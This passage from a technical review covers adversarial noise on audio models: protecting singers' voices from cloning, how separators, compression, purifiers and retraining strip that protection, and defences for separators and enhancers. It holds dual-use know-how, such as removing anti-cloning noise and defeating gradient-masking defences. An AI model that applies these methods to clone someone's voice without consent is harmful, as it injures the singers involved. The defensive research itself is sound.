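To improve transfer, Chen and colleagues also computed noise on several networks at once and penalised noise whose parts work only in combination. For the penalty, they divided each recording into 200 frames and compared the effect of the noise in one frame on its own with its effect when the other frames contained noise too. If the two effects differ a lot, the frames depend on one another in a way that another network may easily break. Each technique improved transfer, and combining them worked best.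 A musician could try both against separators.

### What survives the separator

Chen and colleagues assume that people can easily extract the vocals from a song but don't describe a test in which anyone does. Their main datasets contain singing without accompaniment. They use an excerpt from a backing track for "Amazing Grace" as the second masker and treat the voice and the backing as separate channels. The conversion results therefore apply to a system that receives the protected vocal track directly.

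Separation could remove much of this protection, because the instruments hide some of the noise. For the recordings that supply the voice to be cloned, the protected vocals had a PESQ score of 2.1 alone and over 4.0 with the backing track, out of a maximum of 4.5.

People who extract vocals from a recording for cloning may remove part of its protective noise without knowing that the noise exists. If a guitar has energy 99 in a spectrogram cell and the voice has energy 1, the guitar can mask fairly strong noise there. But a separator that divides the cell in proportion to energy multiplies everything in it by 0.01 when it extracts the voice, so the noise keeps only 1% of its amplitude. The noise survives best in cells where the voice dominates, but the instruments mask less of it there.

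The noise might also disturb the separator, which would add to the protection. A tester could check this by mixing the protected vocals with the backing, extracting them with several separators and then running the conversion. Unprotected songs should go through the same steps, because imperfect separation alone can make a clone worse.

The song's owner could also compute gradients through a separator and an identity network together, as Trinh and colleagues did with a separator and a speech recogniser. The owner could then design the noise to allow for what the separator removes, but again only for separators included in the computation.

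*My Music My Choice*, from a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, instead trains a network that turns a vocal track into a protected version, so a new song doesn't need a separate search for a perturbation. The abstract gives a STOI of 0.944 for the protected vocals and 0.558 for clones made from them. ScienceBlog's *A New Tool Hides Singers’ Voices from the AI Systems* reports 0.912 and 0.420 for tests on 150 MUSDB18 songs. The figures may come from different versions of the experiment, but both pairs show a large drop from the protected vocals to the clones.

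STOI is an odd measure for this purpose because it estimates intelligibility, and a clone could score badly and still sound unmistakably like the singer. The figure for clones also needs a comparison with clones of unprotected vocals, which wouldn't score a perfect 1 either. MUSDB18 contains only 150 songs, so the test must have used all of them. If the network had trained on some of these songs, its scores would overstate how well it works on new music.

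According to the abstract, the protection holds when the vocals are mixed back into full songs. The researchers may have extracted the vocals from the new mix and tried to clone them, or they may have only checked the mix in some other way. The abstract and the press accounts don't describe a separation step. ScienceBlog reports that the instruments mask some of the artefacts in the protected vocals. The same effect makes SongBsAb's noise vulnerable to a separator. The developers still plan to test the tool on more music and compare it with similar methods, according to Binghamton University's *Deepfake songs are exploding. This tool shuts them down* (2026).

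### Removing the noise

Someone who suspects a recording contains protective noise can process the recording before separating or cloning it. Chen and colleagues tested this for voice conversion.

| Treatment of the recording or the system | Reduction in successful conversions |
|---|---|
| MP3, AAC, added white noise, or a diffusion-based purifier | more than 87% |
| Playing the song through a loudspeaker and recording it again | 85–92% |
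| Retraining the conversion system on protected recordings | 68.9% in the worst case |

The first row makes the protection look stronger than it is. For the singer's identity and the lyrics taken separately, the reduction fell to just over half in the worst settings. The overall figure stays high because a conversion must get both right to succeed. Chen and colleagues also point out that these treatments lower the quality of the recording, which makes conversion harder even without the perturbation. Part of the remaining protection may therefore come from the treatment itself. Processing unprotected recordings in the same way would show how much.

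Retraining was the most effective method. It requires pairs of protected and unprotected recordings, which anyone can make from other singers' recordings because SongBsAb's code is public.

Stronger removal methods exist for speech. *De-AntiFake* (Fan et al., 2025) presents a purifier designed to defeat protection against voice cloning. The purifier outperformed earlier ones, and Fan and colleagues conclude that protective noise has limitations as a defence and call for more robust protection. Protective noise for speech differs from noise against a music separator, and no one appears to have tested the latter against a purifier. But noise that works only on the exact model it came from, and only at a low level, seems unlikely to be harder to remove than the noise used to protect speech.

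One response is to make the noise audible, as *SceneGuard* (2025) does by adding background sounds that suit the recording's setting. The protection survived MP3 compression and became stronger after denoising, low-pass filtering and downsampling. The speech remained easy to understand, with a STOI of 0.986. Added background sounds might suit an interview recorded in a café, but few musicians would accept them on a studio recording.

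*Silence-the-Mimic* (2026) keeps the noise below a masking threshold and computes it up to 45.3 times faster than earlier white-box methods. This reduces the time needed to protect a large catalogue but doesn't make the noise harder to remove.

The person removing the noise also has the advantage of acting second. An owner can prepare the noise for known treatments by applying them during the search, as Chen and colleagues suggest, but can't update copies people have already downloaded.

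Someone who has clean recordings of a singer can clone the voice without having to overcome the protective noise. Pal, Juvela and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in Protection against Deepfakes in Speech*, note that voice cloning can now adapt to a new speaker without training on that person. An established singer's older songs can supply the voice, however well the singer protects the new ones. When Chen and colleagues protected only one in ten of the recordings used to represent a singer, the noise still had some effect, but much less than when they protected all ten. Clean recordings are less of a problem for protection against separation, because someone who wants the vocals from a particular song needs a clean copy of that song. A new release can avoid this problem if every version that leaves the studio contains the noise.

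## Defending a separation model

To make a separator work on perturbed recordings, a developer can change the input, the model or the training. The easiest option is to add random noise to every recording before the model processes it.

### Adding white noise to the input

*Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* tested adding Gaussian noise, which sounds like a steady hiss, to attacked speech at several levels and measured how much the denoisers then improved or worsened STOI. Moderate hiss undid part of the damage but didn't restore the normal average STOI gain of about 0.044. It protected reasonably well only at levels that also harm a denoiser's ordinary output. Hiss 15 dB below the recording smoothed out much of the adversarial noise, while hiss as strong as the recording did worse because it also masked the speech.

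The hiss doesn't cancel the adversarial noise. In the linear approximation used earlier, a recording with perturbation $\eta$ and hiss $w$ gives

$$f(x+\eta+w)\approx f(x)+J\eta+Jw .$$

The adversarial change $J\eta$ remains in full, and the hiss adds its own change. Hiss can help only if it is strong enough to alter $J$ so that the model amplifies $\eta$ less. This may be why weak hiss protects so little.

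This defence would probably reduce the output quality of music separators more than that of denoisers, which developers train to remove hiss. In the earlier example, with vocals of energy 1, a mixture of energy 4 and a separation at 6 dB, hiss 15 dB below the mixture has energy 0.126. If all of it ended up in the vocal track, the SDR would fall to 4.2 dB on every song, attacked or not. The developer could instead separate ten copies of the song, each with different hiss, and average the results. The hiss left in the average would lower the SDR by only about 0.2 dB, but separation would take ten times as long, and any mistake the model makes on all ten copies would remain.

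*Voting for the right answer* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used this kind of averaging to protect speaker verification, which checks whether a voice belongs to the claimed speaker. An attack raised the rate of wrongly accepted voices from 2.2% to 71.8%, and averaging the scores of 50 noisy copies reduced it to 4.6%. The noise had a standard deviation 12 times the largest change the attack could make to any sample, and it raised the rate of wrongly rejected genuine speakers from 2.6% to 5.0%.

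In the denoising study, the attacker computed the perturbation without knowing about the hiss. An attacker who does know can follow the gradient averaged over several random draws of hiss, which favours perturbations that work for most draws. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) used this technique, called expectation over transformation, to break several randomised defences of image classifiers.

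Wu and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about the averaging. The rate of wrongly accepted voices rose only from 10.7% to 13.3%, and running the attack for more than about ten steps made little further difference. However, limited computing power restricted them to five noisy copies. Athalye and colleagues ran their attacks for between 100 and 10,000 steps, so a stronger attack on the voting defence remains quite possible.

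Using a denoiser as the filter instead of hiss may do little to remove adversarial perturbations. *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) tested a version of FRCRN trained on ordinary additive noise against perturbations that interfere with speaker recognition. The processed speech scored about the same as the perturbed speech on sound quality, word errors and speaker recognition. A denoiser also gives an attacker another network to exploit, since attacks in the denoising study reduced FRCRN's output to gibberish.

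### When the gradients break

FullSubNet+ resisted the attacks on denoisers better than the other three models, although nobody had designed it to. During the attack, the gradient often reached a norm of $10^{30}$ or more, and the search became numerically unstable.

Taken literally, such a gradient means that noise with a norm of $10^{-30}$ could change STOI by 1. STOI can only vary between −1 and 1, so the gradient can't predict the effect of noise of any realistic size. The denoising study limited each gradient to a norm of 10, but this only shortens the step and doesn't improve its direction.

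A made-up example with a single variable shows why a useless gradient doesn't make a model safe. Let the damage from noise of size $\eta$ be

$$D(\eta)=\eta+10^{-6}\sin(10^{12}\eta).$$

Noise of size 1 does damage of about 1, so a harmful input exists. But the derivative swings between roughly plus and minus one million and has the wrong sign almost half the time, so an attack that follows it fails. An attacker can instead find the true slope to within 0.01% by comparing the damage at noise sizes 0 and 0.01.

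Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences for image classifiers from one 2018 conference. Seven relied on gradients being missing, random, or too large or small to use. Their new attacks broke six of these seven defences completely and one partially. One of their techniques runs the model normally in the forward pass, but in the backward pass it replaces the component that lacks useful gradients with a differentiable approximation.

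This might work on FullSubNet+. The study doesn't identify which component caused the problem, but the model contains LSTMs, which repeat a computation for every frame. Ten seconds of speech has 625 frames of 16 milliseconds, and a gradient that grows by 12% per frame would grow about $10^{30}$-fold over the whole clip. If the LSTMs are the cause, an attacker could stop the backward pass after 50 frames, where the gradient would have grown only about 250-fold, and still run the complete model forwards.

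The results for FullSubNet+ also look like those of a search that sometimes gets stuck. With 5,000 steps, its STOI fell less on average than that of the other three models, but the drop varied more between utterances (a standard deviation of 0.25, against 0.10 to 0.18 for the others).

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest an attack is failing because of bad gradients. The table adapts them to separation.

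| Result | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| One step does more damage than many | Many steps should do at least as well |
| Noise from another model does more damage than white-box noise | White-box attackers have strictly more information |
| Unlimited noise doesn't ruin the separation | Loud enough noise can replace the recording entirely |
| Random noise does damage where computed noise doesn't | The search missed harmful noise that was easy to find |
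| Much louder noise does no more damage | The attacker has more options, so damage should rise |

The last sign appeared in the 2020 music study, where FGSM lowered Open-Unmix's SDR by about 0.4 dB no matter how loud the noise was, so testing with FGSM alone might have made the model look robust.

Noise computed on the other denoisers did no damage to FullSubNet+, so the second sign is absent. This is weak reassurance, because noise barely transferred between any of the denoisers. A better test would estimate the slope from the model's outputs alone, as in the example above. The researchers suspect that FullSubNet+ may be more vulnerable to such black-box attacks, but they didn't run one.

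### Randomness inside the model

*Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* concludes that diffusion models with random sampling are robust "by design". Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann tested a diffusion enhancer called SGMSE+, which starts from the noisy recording's spectrogram with Gaussian noise added. At each of 25 steps, a network estimates how to move towards clean speech, and the program follows that estimate and adds a little new random noise. Because of this randomness, two runs on the same recording give different outputs.

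The researchers also kept the same random draws throughout the attack. This makes the enhancer deterministic, so the gradients no longer vary from run to run. The table compares the diffusion model with the two conventional enhancers from the section on speech. The limited attacks use a masking tolerance of 20 dB and an energy limit of 10.

| Enhancer | Noise | Word error rate against the attacker's sentence | Mixture-to-noise ratio |
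|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Unlimited | 0.02 | −2.9 dB |
| Diffusion, fresh randomness | Unlimited | 0.47 | −11.0 dB |
| Diffusion, frozen path | Unlimited | 0.27 | −7.7 dB |
| Direct | Limited | 0.20 | 12.9 dB |
| Mask | Limited | 0.23 | 12.9 dB |
| Diffusion, fresh randomness | Limited | 0.80 | 7.9 dB |

The diffusion model was clearly harder to steer with this attack, even though the noise was louder. Freezing the random path removed part of this advantage. It isn't clear whether the researchers scored the frozen version with the same path they used in the attack. If they did, 0.27 is what an attacker could achieve against software that always starts from the same random seed.

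The results with unlimited noise can't measure robustness, because the attacker has a solution that needs no search. If $Y$ is the user's recording and $S$ is the attacker's clean one, adding the noise $S-Y$ to $Y$ gives $S$. The enhancer then receives clean speech, which it should return almost unchanged. When the two recordings are about equally loud, this noise is about 3 dB louder than the mixture. Against the diffusion model, the search ended with noise 11 dB louder than the mixture, and the output still had 47 words wrong per 100. The search almost certainly missed a quieter and more accurate solution, which is the third warning sign in the table above.

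One likely reason is that Makarov and colleagues do not describe averaging gradients over random paths. They did use momentum, which carries 40% of each update over to the next, but this amounts to averaging over only about two paths. Athalye and colleagues found that ten random draws per step gave useful gradients against one randomised classifier. Another defence randomly resized and padded images, and its developers had reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack. Averaging over the randomness lowered this to zero, even when an attack had to work in all ten of ten runs to count as successful.

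Attacking the diffusion enhancer takes 150 steps of 25 forward passes each, or 3,750 in total. Averaging over ten paths would raise this to 37,500, but the attack would still be possible.

Other experiments in the study also give reason to doubt that randomness is the main protection. Makarov and colleagues trained versions of the enhancer with different levels of random noise. With unlimited adversarial noise, the version with the weakest random noise was the hardest to steer (word error rate 0.69) and the one with the strongest was the easiest (0.28). Taking more sampling steps also made the attack harder, raising the error rate from 0.22 at 15 steps to 0.57 at 35. More steps may make the model more robust, but they also make the computation deeper, which can spoil the gradients, as it perhaps did in FullSubNet+.

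The enhancer's ordinary mistakes could account for some of the errors too. Makarov and colleagues don't report a word error rate for its output without an attack. If it normally got 10 words wrong per 100, that would explain about a fifth of the 0.47. Running it on the attacker's clean recordings would give this rate and show how well the simple solution $S-Y$ works.

Finally, even when an attack fails to impose a sentence, the enhancer may not have worked for its user. In the limited attack on the diffusion model, the output's automatic quality rating averaged 2.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. The study gives no rating for the unattacked output and doesn't report how many of the original words survived. An attack meant only to ruin the speech might have succeeded.

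### Adversarial training

The defences so far leave the model's parameters alone. Adversarial training computes harmful noise during training and teaches the model to separate correctly in spite of it. For a separator $f_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{C(\eta)\le\delta}\ \|f_\theta(x+\eta)-y\|^2\Big].$$

The inner maximisation looks for the worst permitted noise for each training mixture $x$, and the outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to reduce the resulting error. The developer has the true source $y$, so the search can generally start from the clean mixture.

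The main drawback of adversarial training is the extra computation. Each attack step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training update, so an update with $K$ attack steps takes about $K+1$ times as much. Training that normally takes a week would take eight weeks with seven attack steps and nearly six years with the 300 steps of the 2020 music attack.

Using fewer steps is risky. Athalye and colleagues describe an image classifier whose developers trained it against a fairly weak attack and reported 80% accuracy under that attack. A stronger attack reduced its accuracy to 30%. A classifier trained against a better attack, without the first one's extra input encoding, kept 47% accuracy. This was the best result among the defences tested on the same images, but far below the roughly 95% that an ordinary classifier achieves on them without an attack.

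The choice of limit $C$ also matters, because training on noise that obeys one kind of limit gives only partial protection against noise that obeys another. A separator trained on noise with a fixed peak level might still fail on noise that follows the loudness of the music, so the developer should train with the shaped noise that an attacker would use. Enforcing the hard per-patch limit described earlier would add little computation.

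Searches found no music separator or speech enhancer trained against attacks on itself, so there are no quality figures for such a model, with or without an attack. The nearest match is *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition using Joint Adversarial Fine-tuning* (2022), which uses a TasNet denoiser to clean up recordings before they reach a speech recogniser, the target of the attacks. To save time, the researchers computed the adversarial recordings in advance, with 10 to 200 steps each.

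Precomputed noise would probably help a separator less, because it would come from an earlier version of the model. Noise made for one separator does little harm to another, even one with the same architecture, so the stored noise would become less effective against the model as its parameters changed during training.

In *MIXPGD*, Huq, Zhang and Hu (2023) trained a speech recogniser on adversarial recordings generated by a mixture of supervised and unsupervised methods. Under white-box attack, its word error rate was 4.1% lower than that of the best earlier models. Developers of separation models could try a similar mixture, generating some perturbations with the true source as the reference and the rest with the model's own output.

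It is hard to predict how much this training would reduce separation quality on clean songs. In the worked example for Demucs, the error energy grew by 890 times the noise energy, equivalent to amplifying the noise's amplitude about 30 times. A good separator has to pass the singing through at its original level, but there is no obvious reason it must amplify any sound 30 times. The training may therefore be able to reduce this amplification somewhat without making the separation of clean songs much worse.

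### Combining or switching models

Because adversarial noise transfers so poorly between models, the denoising study proposes running several models together or choosing one at random for each recording, but it didn't test either idea.

Averaging the outputs of $M$ models should help against noise computed for only one of them. If the noise changes that model's output by $\Delta$ and does not affect the others, the average changes by $\Delta/M$, and the energy of the change falls by a factor of $M^2$. In the Demucs example, the attack added error of energy 0.71 and lowered the SDR by 5.8 dB. Averaging with a second model that makes the same ordinary errors but is unaffected by the noise would reduce the loss to 2.3 dB. With three such models added, for four in total, the loss would be 0.7 dB.

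An attacker who knows all the models can include them all in the search for a perturbation. *Amicable examples for informed source separation* showed that a single perturbation can control two very different separators almost independently, helping one while ruining the other. Harming both should be no harder. By the same arithmetic as for protecting a song against several separators, attacking four models as sensitive as Demucs would raise the noise from 37 to 31 dB below the music. Listeners in the 2020 study still did little better than guessing at about that level.

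Random switching has the same weakness, although it requires running only one model per song. Athalye and colleagues also note that combined defences are usually not much stronger than their strongest part. A combination probably works best if the developer keeps at least one model private, since the attacker then has no gradients for it. Much of the protection then comes from secrecy and lasts only until someone copies or imitates the private model.

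### Checking a claimed defence

A tester who wants to know whether a defence works should check the following:

1. The attack came after the defence was final, and the attacker knew how the defence works.
2. The report gives the separation quality on clean recordings with and without the defence. Hiss that costs 2 dB on every song is a poor answer to a rare attack.
3. The undefended model fails under the same attack at the same noise level. Otherwise the attack may simply be weak.
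4. Damage increases with louder noise, and unlimited noise ruins the separation completely.
5. Doubling the number of attack steps makes no difference. For a random defence, doubling the number of draws per step makes no difference either, and the final score comes from fresh draws.
6. Attacks that don't use the model's gradients do no better than those that do.
7. The score uses the most damaging attack for each recording. If one attack ruins half of the songs and another ruins the other half, each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who tries both ruins every song.
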